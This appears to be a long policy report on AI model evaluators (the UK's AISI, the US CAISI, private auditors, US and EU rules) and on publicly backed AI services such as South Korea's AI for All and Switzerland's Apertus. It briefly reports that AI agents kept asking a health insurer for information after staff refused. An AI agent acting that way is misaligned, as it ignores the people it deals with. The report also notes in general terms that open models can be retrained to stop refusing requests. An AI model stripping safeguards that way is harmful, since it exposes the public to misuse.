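The AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by March 2026, according to DSIT (2026). It also publishes research that no single customer would have much reason to buy. For example, it found that openly released models trailed the best closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

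AISI's access to new models is less secure than its budget. After reports that two American companies' new models would be off limits, AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed in October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that this followed work with developers and the US government. A British evaluator may therefore need the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the developers.

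The clearest sign of AISI's influence came on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham, speaking to a parliamentary committee, quoted a letter AISI's directors had sent him (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), including its conclusion that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The letter also warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

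Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. This is influence over what a government discusses, but Burnham may have been seeking expert support for a policy he already favoured. Nothing he announced requires a developer to change or delay a model.

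### What happened to CAISI in 2026

In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as head of CAISI. Transformer reports that observers attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no explanation, and the agreements may have continued. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

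CAISI also had little say when the government began to intervene in releases. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's technology days before it went offline, and CAISI's new head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with the company soon afterwards. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary, a former AI adviser and several business leaders. Two of them later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

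This account depends heavily on one Transformer article, which relies on two anonymous sources for CAISI's current role. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also funds AI safety work, so its writers may be more sympathetic to CAISI than the administration is. Outsiders can easily verify the removal of the director and the web page, but it is much harder for them to establish how much weight officials gave to CAISI's tests.

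If the account is right, political control affected some parts of CAISI's work far more than others. The executive branch chose the director, controlled publication and decided whether to heed the results, but testing and research continued throughout. Congress also rejected the White House's proposed fiscal 2026 cuts to NIST and provided up to $10 million for CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*.

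An unpublished test loses much of its value as a public good. The government and the developer can still use it, but outsiders such as a bank in Brazil learn nothing from it. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether an evaluator is honest. A government evaluator has its own reason to be lenient if a report that embarrasses the administration could get its director fired. There is no evidence that CAISI softened a finding, but outsiders can't check its unpublished assessments.

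H.R. 9363 would write CAISI's existence and duties into law, so a future administration could not abolish it without Congress. But a president could still replace its director or ignore its advice, and companies' cooperation would remain voluntary, as House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* makes clear. A duty to publish, with exceptions for dangerous details, would more directly address what went wrong in June.

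AISI has no better formal protection. It is part of a ministry, so a hostile minister could replace its leaders or keep its reports private. But it does have political support. A Conservative government founded it, and Labour governments have kept it and increased its funding. It also has personal links to the government. Jade Leung, who was its chief technology officer while also advising the prime minister on AI, became its vice-chair in September 2026 and now advises the government's AI taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Such links help the institute while its allies are in office, but could hurt it if their opponents take power.

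The White House has meanwhile created another body concerned with the same questions, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. CAISI may still gain from this, since Transformer reports that officials expect it to have a crucial role in voluntary standards for models.

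### How private evaluators get money and access

A president can't dismiss the head of a private evaluator. Private evaluators range from commercial security firms such as Irregular to non-profits, and they get their money from some mixture of developers' fees, philanthropic grants and government contracts. Developers also offer researchers credits to use their models for free. OpenAI offers to pay every outside assessor, but some refuse payment on principle, so two evaluators of the same model can have quite different financial interests in the result.

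Grants avoid the issuer-pays problem but can create a political one. Many safety evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters often worry about human extinction. Trump administration officials distrusted these evaluators because of their ideological leanings, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Some of the evaluators have nevertheless met CAISI, and in September the president endorsed outside audits. An administration that distrusts private evaluators can't close them, but it can discourage companies from hiring them or exclude them from an official scheme.

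When a developer lets a private evaluator test a model before release, the developer decides whether the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings or only send it questions. It may also limit the time, the number of tests and what the evaluator can publish. After release, anyone can buy access to a commercial model, but a researcher who probes it for dangerous behaviour may break the terms of service and lose their account. Some researchers have therefore called for a "safe harbour", a promise that developers will not punish or sue people for good-faith testing.

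Publishing a model's weights removes most of the developer's control over testing, because any evaluator with enough computing power can then run whatever tests it likes. AISI could compare recent Chinese open models with closed ones without needing the Chinese developers' permission. But testing at that stage comes too late to stop the release, and nobody can recall the copies.

### What an independent evaluation needs

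Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that freedom from a developer's influence is only one of three requirements for independent evaluation. First, an evaluator must be able to use its own judgement and report its findings without undue pressure from the developer or from whoever supplies its computers, money and data. Second, it must have the practical means to run and repeat its tests. Third, it must be able to continue its work over time, since an assessment of last year's model is of little use in judging this year's. An evaluator could publish freely and still fail the third requirement because its funding was about to run out.

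Adan and colleagues divide control over an evaluation into two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to score it and how to interpret the results. Infrastructure authority is control over computing power, data, funding and access to the model. The combinations produce four kinds of arrangement.

| | The evaluator has at least some control of resources | Others control the resources |
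|---|---|---|
| **The evaluator designs the test** | Constrained independence: it can work alone, but on a limited scale | Dependent innovation: it has the ideas but can't carry them out alone |
| **Others design the test** | Execution without design: it runs someone else's test | Extractive collaboration: it supplies data or labour for someone else's test |

The study applied this scheme to documents from twelve African evaluation projects between 2022 and 2025. In many projects, African researchers contributed data, knowledge of languages and individual tasks, while institutions elsewhere controlled the infrastructure and the overall method. Projects that had design authority but not infrastructure authority achieved at most partial independence.

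To see whether scarce resources in Africa alone explained this, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by an international network of ten government institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and the main testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any models. Most network members are in rich countries, yet the same pattern appeared among them: the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models.

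The finding about partial independence is less informative than it first appears. The researchers' test of independence partly measures whether an evaluator can keep working across model releases without fear of losing its infrastructure. An evaluator whose suppliers can withdraw that infrastructure will do badly on this test almost by definition. The sample is also small and depends on what the projects chose to document. The scheme is more useful for identifying what a particular evaluator lacks than for proving that one kind of arrangement causes another.

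Public money seems to solve only part of the problem for the largest evaluators. AISI can design its own tests, hire staff and buy computing power, but it still needs developers' consent to test their models. CAISI can also design tests, but its superiors decide whether anyone may read the results. A private evaluator with a three-year grant may have more secure funding than CAISI, but it has no greater right to access the models.

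Adan and colleagues count philanthropic grants as under an evaluator's control because the donor can't withdraw them during the funded period. They count credits from a developer as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that standard, some of Britain's newest publicly funded work depends partly on industry. The government's £165 million biosecurity initiative will also receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The initiative has wider aims than testing those companies' models, but any part of it that did test them would rely on help from the companies it was judging.

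### Competition for staff, access and attention

Public and private evaluators compete most directly for staff. AISI alone employs more than 100 technical specialists, a large share of the few hundred in the field. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", in which they would work for the government for a limited time.

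AISI already recruits heavily from the industry. Its research leaders have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Leung led OpenAI's governance team. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. These people know how developers build and test models, which a career civil servant would take years to learn. Their industry backgrounds also raise the risk of capture. Short postings would bring in current knowledge but increase that risk. If higher public salaries only drew staff away from non-profit evaluators, the total amount of testing might hardly change.

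Competition between evaluators for access to models is harder to observe. Outside tests take up the time of a developer's engineers, who are usually busy before a release, so the developer may not want to work with every evaluator that asks. A private firm under contract can offer confidentiality and a fixed timetable. A government institute can offer knowledge of real attacks through its links with security agencies, and a finding that sceptical customers may trust more, but it also reports to ministers who might later regulate the developer. Developers that fear regulation therefore have a reason to prefer private testers, while those that want official approval have a reason to invite the government.

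Some companies use both government and private evaluators, as OpenAI did with AISI and Irregular for GPT-6 Astra. A second evaluator using a different method can find problems the first would miss. If one evaluator is lenient, the other may still report a serious fault.

Developers largely control which findings the public sees, since many appear first in the safety reports that accompany new models. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses found by AISI but none found by CAISI. This may be because AISI, which has a larger budget and staff, was doing more useful work. But CAISI may also have found weaknesses that the government or the companies preferred not to disclose, so the lack of CAISI findings in the reports is weak evidence about the quality of its testing.

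AISI also helps its private competitors by giving away Inspect, a software platform for running evaluations that DSIT describes as an international reference point. A small evaluator that uses Inspect does not have to build its own system, and teams that use the same software can more easily repeat each other's tests. The mixed-oligopoly literature suggests a similar role for a public body in shared research.

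Free government testing could instead hurt commercial evaluators, who would struggle to sell a test that the government offered for nothing. Burnham has offered AI companies AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models. For now, AISI's limited capacity reduces the threat. Developers can also use both services, so they don't face the choice between a public queue and a private seller that causes the worst results in Mekonnen's model. The threat would grow if a developer could present a free AISI test as a substitute for a paid audit.

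A draft US bill, the Great American AI Act, would move CAISI, the government evaluator, out of NIST and have it license and oversee independent verification organisations. Leading developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The supervisory role could suit CAISI, because checking the work of several audit firms takes fewer people than testing every model. But if CAISI continued to test models itself, it would be licensing its own competitors. It might be too strict with firms that threatened its position, or too reluctant to admit that a firm it had licensed was incompetent.

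### Rules that create demand for evaluators

Until recently, developers bought outside evaluation only if they wanted to. Commitments and laws in America and Europe are changing that, but they differ in how much control they leave to developers.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 asks companies to adopt four layers of checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour during training and after release. An internal team should check that those controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment. An independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord.

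The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that the accord sets no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and doesn't define what makes an auditor independent. The government will neither choose nor approve the auditors, and companies don't have to publish the results. An auditor that found a serious fault would report it to the board, which could decide whether to act on it.

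The companies met officials on 3 December and, according to CNA (2026), each agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. As of early December, no company's choice of auditor under the accord seems to be public.

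That timetable leaves four weeks between the meeting and the hiring deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to using independent evaluators, so they could extend existing relationships. Other companies may have to choose quickly from a small field. The order is also awkward, because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls the auditors will assess.

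Specialist evaluators may not get all of this work. A general audit firm could probably do much of the work of checking whether a company's controls operate as intended, since this is a familiar task in banking and other regulated industries. Finding out whether a model can help with a biological attack takes quite different skills, so a company that hired an experienced auditor could still know little about that risk unless it also paid for tests of the model.

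The Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, also let the developer choose and pay its auditor, but they are compulsory, and a developer that doesn't follow the Act's requirements breaks the law. A published summary lets customers, journalists and investors see whether the auditor found a breach and act on it. Annual contracts may also encourage new firms to enter the field, because firms can expect demand to last longer than one administration's support for the accord.

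The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models when it lacks the information to judge whether a developer is complying, or when it is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU. It can use its own staff or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

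| Rule | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 | The company | The company | The company's board |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The developer, the state if there is a breach, and readers of the published summary |
| Commission evaluations, since August 2026 | The Commission | The EU budget | The Commission |

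The American rules mainly create work for private evaluators, who will have few customers. If each of the accord's six signatories bought one audit a year, the market would be six contracts, and losing one could seriously damage a specialist firm. Random assignment removed this kind of dependence in Gujarat. The accord also has no regulator like Gujarat's, whose penalties gave the audits force.

The Commission's power addresses both objections, since the developer doesn't choose the evaluator and the Commission can act on what it learns. But the Commission can use this power only to investigate particular cases, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will test each new model before release. The Commission will also need people who can design good tests. Adan and colleagues used its AI Office as their example of an institute that, in the joint exercises they studied, ran tests others had designed.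 That record covers only a few exercises, and the office may have chosen a modest role in them. Still, although the Commission has the legal right to examine any model on the European market, it could end up relying on methods from AISI, which has no such right, or from private firms that also work for the developers.

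## Publicly backed AI models and free services beside commercial ones

Some governments help supply AI models, either by paying for a free chatbot or by releasing a model that anyone can copy and run. Most of these projects are so new that much more is known about their funding and rules than about their effects.

### South Korea's AI for All

The largest is South Korea's AI for All, due to open to the public on 15 December 2026. The Business Times' *South Korea bets free AI can loosen ChatGPT's grip* describes it as free AI for each of the country's 52 million citizens, with no subscription or usage limit. The services should also act as agents, carrying out tasks such as booking a restaurant or applying for a certificate.

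According to *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026), the science ministry chose the three groups of companies led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao from six applicants in August. Kakao also runs KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app.

In return for the state's chips and help with running costs, the operators must keep the basic service free and build it mainly on Korean technology. Kim's *An 'AI ladder' for the whole nation* (2026) reports that Korean models must account for at least 50 per cent of the service, and models from Korean companies other than the operator for at least 30 per cent. The ministry gave applicants up to 50 points for accessibility and their plans to attract users, 30 for quality, stability and security combined, and 20 for helping the Korean AI industry. A bidder with excellent safeguards could therefore lose to one with better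 plans to attract users. The ministry kept the scores secret at the applicants' request, so outsiders cannot tell how well the winners scored on security.

The ministry's main argument is about access. About 23 million Koreans use generative AI, and by its count 21 million of them rely on free versions of foreign services such as ChatGPT and Gemini. These versions limit daily use, so the ministry expects a growing gap between people who pay and people who don't. President Lee Jae Myung gave a different reason at a cabinet meeting on 1 December. He said that the country was developing public AI to prevent leaks of national data, and cited a breach involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*. The spillover that would justify a subsidy on safety grounds is a chatbot helping its user harm someone else, and neither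 argument is about that.

### What the operators gain, and why Naver stayed out

Besides providing chips and subsidies, the state is promoting the operators' services under a shared brand and connecting them to government systems that a foreign chatbot would struggle to reach. SK Telecom, for example, plans to let users obtain 83 kinds of official certificate. The operators can also earn money from more advanced functions, as long as this doesn't undermine the programme's public purpose. According to TechRadar, the ministry gave the data in users' prompts as an example of a revenue source.

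The programme also gives Korean models customers they might not have won alone. SK Telecom already has an AI service with more than 10 million monthly users. It will rename the service A.ll and close its chatbot based on foreign models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (2026). The main replacement, A.X K2, came out of a separate government project to develop Korean models, so the state has supported both the model's development and its use. Smaller developers such as Upstage and Motif benefit from the 30 per cent rule, and their models will run in both SK Telecom's and KT's services.

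The ministry's conditions made it hard for small companies whose losses had reduced their capital, as is common among start-ups, to become full members of a group. Kakao set up a looser alliance for them, according to Kim's *Government's first check of 'AI for All' on the 16th* (2026).

Naver, the country's largest mobile platform operator, did not apply. It said it had considered the project but preferred to concentrate on its existing AI business. Nam adds that Naver reportedly expected limited returns because of the tight timetable and the requirement to use other companies' models. That requirement most disadvantages companies that want to promote their own models, as Naver does with HyperCLOVA X. Naver also had its own free AI services, so it needed the government's help less than a company trying to enter the market.

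Naver may also have feared another embarrassing failure. In January the government had eliminated it from the project to develop Korean models because of doubts about the independence of HyperCLOVA X's data. But Naver and Kakao help the interior ministry run a separate AI assistant for citizens, according to Seo's *Opposition seeks to cut AI innovation team's entire 2027 budget* (2026). Naver's absence from AI for All therefore looks more like a judgement about the terms than an objection to public AI. This is consistent with the prediction that developers welcome subsidies for their own models, though one company's decision is weak evidence.

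The government is also trying to build AI services with its own staff, but has so far struggled to hire them. A team set up in the science ministry in July advertised 26 specialist posts. Eleven candidates passed, but four withdrew, and the ministry expected to appoint only seven. The normal salary ceiling for 23 of the posts was below 100 million won (about $76,000). Korean AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned an average of 107 million won, and some at large companies earned about twice that. The National Assembly's budget office warned that the team's work might duplicate AI for All, and the opposition wanted to eliminate the team's entire 6.8 billion won budget.

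Hart and colleagues' model compares the incentives of public managers and contractors, but a government that can't hire enough engineers has little choice but to use contractors. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, goes further and wants the state to build as few public chatbots as possible. In Kim's *Government pours 9.4 trillion won into AI* (2026), he argues that public agencies should buy Korean commercial services so that start-ups have sales they can show other customers. AI for All is a compromise between these approaches, since companies build the services but the government sets the price and chooses who takes part.

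### Two weeks before launch

Hardly anyone outside the project has used the new services. A closed trial began on 16 October with staff from the companies and public agencies involved, according to Yoo's *SKT, KT and Kakao begin 'AI for All' beta* (2026). On 1 December the trial was still limited to people connected with the service, SBS reported in *'AI for All' to launch on the 15th of this month*.

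Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the cabinet that day that the services had reached 90 per cent of the performance of paid foreign ones. He named no test or rival model in his reported remarks, so the figure is hard to check. In August, the head of the Korean AI company 42Maru had said Korean models were not yet good enough to compete with foreign ones, based on benchmarks and trials with members of the public. The models may have improved since then, but the first independent comparisons will probably come after the launch. Bae also said the complete version would not be ready until the end of 2027.

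The president was openly sceptical about the plan, asking why people would switch when the services they already used were more convenient, according to OhmyNews' *'AI for All' offers 90% of paid foreign performance for free*. He opposed making the service free and suggested giving citizens coupons so that the companies would have to compete for them. He also suggested a "data dividend" that would pay people more the more they used the service, because their use helps to improve it. Bae later said that the service would stay free to citizens and that the government would eventually consider a dividend, according to Segye Ilbo's *Public AI services unified under the name 'AI for All'*.

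Funding for 2027 is less in doubt. On 2 December, the National Assembly approved a science ministry budget of 29.7 trillion won ($22.5 billion), including 9.4 trillion for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The AI total matches the government's September draft, which set aside 250 billion won (about $190 million) for AI for All. The programme's final amount is less certain, because the ministry published only about two pages on its budget after the vote, as SBS noted in *Science ministry budget of 29.7 trillion won next year*.

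If the Assembly left the 250 billion won unchanged, the programme will cost less than 5,000 won (about $3.60) per citizen, which is probably too little to decide many votes. The draft placed the programme in the citizens' participatory budget, which funds projects that the public helps propose and select. That budget grew from 13.7 billion won in 2026 to 301 billion, and AI for All accounts for more than 80 per cent of it, according to Son's *Citizens' participatory budget hits record 301 billion won* (2026). Its place in this budget formally links the programme to public demand but doesn't show how many taxpayers want it.

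### Users, capacity and rivals

Kakao is aiming for 5 million monthly users by the end of December and 10 million by the end of 2027, according to The Korea Times. The first target is about a fifth of ChatGPT's estimated 23.45 million monthly users in South Korea. The second would exceed Gemini's current 8.45 million and Claude's 2.41 million.

Kakao could meet its December target in two weeks without persuading many people to change their habits, because KakaoTalk is on about 50 million phones and a monthly count includes anyone who tries the new service once. SK Telecom has an even larger advantage, because its existing users will find a different service under a similar name. Changes in the use of ChatGPT and Gemini would be better evidence than user counts of whether AI for All is replacing foreign AI. If it attracts millions of people and the foreign services lose no users, it will have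 reached new users or given existing ones an extra chatbot, but it won't have replaced much foreign AI.

The government expects to rent about 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips with the 2027 money, enough for roughly 10 million daily users, according to Seo's *Science ministry to put 9.4 trillion won into AI next year* (2026). At the same ratio, the 512 available at launch would serve about 2.6 million people a day. The operators can add their own chips, and many monthly users won't use the service every day. But an agent that searches, compares and books uses far more computing power than a chatbot that answers one question, so the official estimate could be optimistic. In Mekonnen's model, crowding at a free service lets a private seller charge more, so the price of paid services could rise if the operators introduce limits or delays.

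The 250 billion won comes to 25,000 won, or about $19, a year for each of 10 million daily users. One month of a leading commercial service costs $20 to $30. The operators will have to cover the rest of their costs somehow, so their plans for users' data matter a great deal.

Pickle, a private Korean-language rival, has already shown that people will try a new agent without a subsidy. Made by a Korean start-up based in Silicon Valley, it makes reservations and phones customer service centres for its users, and it gained more than 400,000 monthly users in just over 40 days. Its popularity has brought it into conflict with several organisations, some of which belong to AI for All. Its connection to KakaoTalk lasted only a day. The three mobile carriers, SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus, have stopped AI agents from making enquiries for customers, citing identity checks and data protection. SK Telecom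 and KT each lead a group in AI for All, and LG Uplus belongs to Kakao's group.

The national railway company, Korail, blocked Pickle to keep ticket sales fair and reliable. On 2 December it signed an agreement to let the three AI for All services help people book tickets. There may be good reasons for the difference, since a railway can agree on security rules more easily with three known partners than with every start-up. Still, a state-owned company has given access to the state-backed services after blocking their most popular competitor. This is the kind of barrier that the research on public enterprises warns about, although there is no evidence that Korail intended to help AI for All. If Pickle can get the same access by meeting the same conditions, the concern will largely disappear.

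### Models that anyone can run

European governments have put more of their effort into openly released models. The best known is Apertus, which comes from three taxpayer-funded Swiss institutions, the federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its developers publish the training data and methods as well as the weights, so other researchers can study how the model was made. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can now understand images, uses software tools better and handles four times as much text at once.

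Public AI, a non-profit that offers Apertus as a chatbot, calls the first version the most powerful open-source language model ever released by a public institution. This is a modest claim, because few public institutions have released one. The developers said in their 2025 technical report that Apertus came close to the best fully open models on tests in many languages, and matched or beat some models whose developers release only the weights. Those comparisons were with other models that people could download for free, so they give no reason to think that Apertus can match the leading commercial services of late 2026.

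Public AI has run open models for the public since September 2025. It hosts Apertus, the European model EuroLLM and the Spanish model ALIA, and lets software developers build on them. The service is meant to reduce dependence on large technology companies, but its computing partners include Amazon Web Services and Intel as well as public supercomputing centres in Germany and Australia.

The organisation Public AI only partly fits Vincent and colleagues' definition of public AI, because they want accountable public bodies to govern it. Swiss public institutions made the model, but Public AI, a private organisation, decides how to present it and which safeguards to add. Public AI also campaigns for more public investment in AI, so it has an interest in the success of the models it hosts. It publishes its software openly and asks volunteers to improve it, which keeps costs down, but volunteers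 are less dependable than paid staff.

OpenEuroLLM is at an earlier stage. It brings together about 20 universities, companies and computing centres, and the European Union is paying a little over half of its €37.4 million budget. Its Prelude 9B is a base model, meaning that it has been trained to continue text but not to answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Its makers advise against using it as a chatbot without further safety work. Prelude has nine billion parameters, or weights (hence "9B"), compared with 688 billion for SK Telecom's A.X K2. More parameters don't always make a better model, but a system as small as Prelude is more useful as a starting point for specialised tools than as a rival to ChatGPT.

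*Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Current AI, a non-profit that wants to create a free "public option" for AI, especially for people whose languages existing models handle badly. The French government contributed the first €100 million in 2025. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce also support it, and commitments now exceed $400 million. Chief executive Ayah Bdeir says the backers do not expect a financial return.

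Current AI has secured less than a fifth of the $2.5 billion it hopes to raise over five years. South Korea's planned spending on AI for All in 2027 alone is nearly half of what Current AI has secured. Google DeepMind's support for Current AI is a little surprising, since a successful public option would compete with its own Gemini. It may believe in the cause, or it may expect Current AI to serve people who would never have become profitable customers.

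| Project | Who pays | Who runs it | Best evidence of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for All | Taxpayers and the operators | Three groups of companies | The minister's figure of 90 per cent of paid foreign services |
| Apertus | Swiss taxpayers | Two universities and a supercomputing centre | The 2025 version was close to the best fully open models |
| Public AI | Partners supply models and computing power | A non-profit | Depends on the model the user chooses |
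| OpenEuroLLM | The EU and the project's members | A consortium | Prelude 9B is not ready for use as a chatbot |
| Current AI | France, foundations and companies | A non-profit | None yet that allows a comparison |

Reliable figures on use are even scarcer than figures on quality. Download counts are a poor measure of how much open models are used, because one company might download a model and serve a million customers with it, while a thousand researchers might each try it once and delete it.

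### Are public models safer?

A public body can require stronger safeguards than the market would supply, but only if it chooses to. South Korea has so far put far more money into making AI powerful and available than into making it safe. The 2027 draft budget allocated 27.4 billion won to AI safety and trust and more than 6 trillion to performance and infrastructure, according to Edaily's *'Only pressing the AI accelerator?'* (2026). Park's *AI safety budget trails performance and infrastructure by 224 times* (2026) gives the ratio as 224 to 1. AI for All alone was due to get about nine times as much as safety and trust. Some spending on other projects probably improves safety too, so these figures exaggerate the gap, but different accounting would not close it.

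The ministry promised to publish a safety plan in December, the same month as the launch. Officials inspected the trial services privately in October, and preparations for the launch include privacy and security measures, according to Telecompaper's *Korea outlines plans for 'AI for Everyone' services*. The operators have also described some safeguards. SK Telecom's agent tells the person who answers the phone that it is an AI acting for a customer. Kakao is preparing checks to stop agents built by outside developers from taking personal data without permission. These protections are sensible but address only a few of the ways an agent could cause harm. Neither the ministry nor the operators seem to have published tests of how the models respond to dangerous requests.

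The timetable may have made thorough testing harder. In October an SK Telecom manager said that because foreign companies were moving so fast, his company preferred to launch quickly and improve the service as customers reacted. The company was still reviewing problems with identity checks, security and payments at the time. Private companies often launch products this way, and SK Telecom did so despite receiving public funding. A trial with employees is also unlikely to reveal how criminals or distressed teenagers would use a service.

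It is also unclear who would be responsible for a harmful mistake. Nik Kairinos, whose company RAIDS AI sells testing services, asked in TechRadar whether the government, the company or both would answer for one. The question has become more urgent because agents act on people's behalf. The National Health Insurance Service has already had trouble with AI agents that kept asking for information after staff told them that only the person concerned could have a consultation. The public services planned for 2026 include tax advice and a system to detect children and adolescents in crisis, where mistakes could be serious.

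Keeping AI for All's data in the country could protect it from foreign companies and meets the president's security concern, but it doesn't settle what Korean companies such as SK Telecom or Kakao may do with it. People who ask about benefits may reveal their income, illnesses or debts. If operators can profit from prompts, they have a reason to collect more of this information than they need. The president's data dividend would also give users a reason to share more.

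The safety measures behind Apertus are better documented, although they mostly address different problems. Its developers removed toxic text and personal information from the training data, respected websites' requests not to be used for AI training, and trained the model in a way that makes it less likely to repeat its data word for word. These steps protect writers and people whose details appear online. They protect much less against misuse, since a model can learn to write malicious code from legal, non-toxic text.

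Open release also makes safeguards harder to maintain. A host such as Public AI can filter requests, but anyone who dislikes the filter can run Apertus elsewhere, and someone with modest technical skill can retrain an open model to stop refusing requests. The publisher of an open model usually accepts no liability for what others do with it, so whoever offers the model to the public is mainly responsible. A hospital that built an advice service on Prelude 9B would have to pay for the missing safety work and handle complaints if that work was inadequate.

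Evaluators can test an open model without its developer's consent. If the model is fully open, like Apertus, they can also search its training data for the source of a fault. But private companies release open models too, so these advantages come from openness rather than public ownership.

Public models may well cause less harm than leading commercial ones because they are less capable. A model that writes poor malicious code is of little use to a skilled attacker, whatever its safeguards. That protection would shrink if governments caught up. South Korea is trying to do so, with 3.85 trillion won in its draft budget to strengthen its AI computing power, including 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips.

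### Competitors, fallbacks and subsidies

Of these projects, only AI for All will soon compete with commercial chatbots for a large share of a country's population. It also subsidizes Korean companies. The rules on Korean models make sense only if supporting the domestic industry is a goal in itself, because a state that only wanted to help people who can't afford good AI could give them coupons for any chatbot, including ChatGPT. The president's coupons could serve either purpose, depending on whether people could spend them on foreign services.

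Current AI also wants to attract ordinary users, but it has to spread its money across many countries and languages. It could have more effect where commercial services are weak than in countries like South Korea, where tens of millions of people already use them.

Some governments offer chatbots for narrower uses instead of competing with commercial AI models. Britain launched GOV.UK Chat in May 2026 to answer questions about government information, and more than 60 public agencies in Singapore use a shared system for similar services. These chatbots mainly replace phone calls and searches of official websites, so they can be useful without the expense of matching the newest commercial model.

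Apertus and Prelude 9B are valuable mainly as fallbacks. Suppose a company values a commercial model at £100 a month per employee and an open public model at £40, and that running the public model costs £10. The public model would leave the company £30 better off, so the commercial supplier can't charge more than £70 without losing the customer. The company can therefore save money even if it never uses the public model. If competition has already pushed the commercial price down to £20, the public model doesn't affect the price, but it still protects the company if competition weakens or its supplier cuts it off.

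The American export controls on Anthropic's models in 2026 showed that the second danger is real. A Swiss hospital with a copy of Apertus could keep using it whatever the American government decided, if it had suitable computers and staff who could run it. Public AI makes this fallback easier to try, but customers of its own service would still depend on its partners for computing power.

A fallback also needs regular updates. Almost eleven months passed between the first Apertus and version 1.5, and commercial models improved greatly in that time. In the example, if the commercial model's value rose to £150 while the public model's stayed at £40, the supplier could charge up to £120 before the company left. If a government paid to build an open model once and then stopped, the model would protect buyers a little less every year.

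## What surveys show about public support

Large majorities of Americans want rules for AI and want someone to test powerful models before release. There is much less evidence on whether they want the government to do the testing, and almost none on whether they would pay higher taxes to fund that testing or a public chatbot. Pollsters often treat these four opinions as one. Someone could strongly support rules and outside testing but want private auditors to do the testing and the companies to pay for it.

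### A choice experiment in seven countries

The strongest study is the conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which covers the choices of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The survey company Dynata collected the responses online in December 2025.

Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Its rules came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose the proposal they preferred from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale.

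People chose about 56 per cent of the proposals that emphasised safety and 44 per cent of those that emphasised innovation, a gap of about 12 percentage points. The proposals' features were combined at random, so safety proposals were no more likely than innovation proposals to involve the government, and the emphasis on safety must explain the gap. The gap between government and company authority was only about 3 points.

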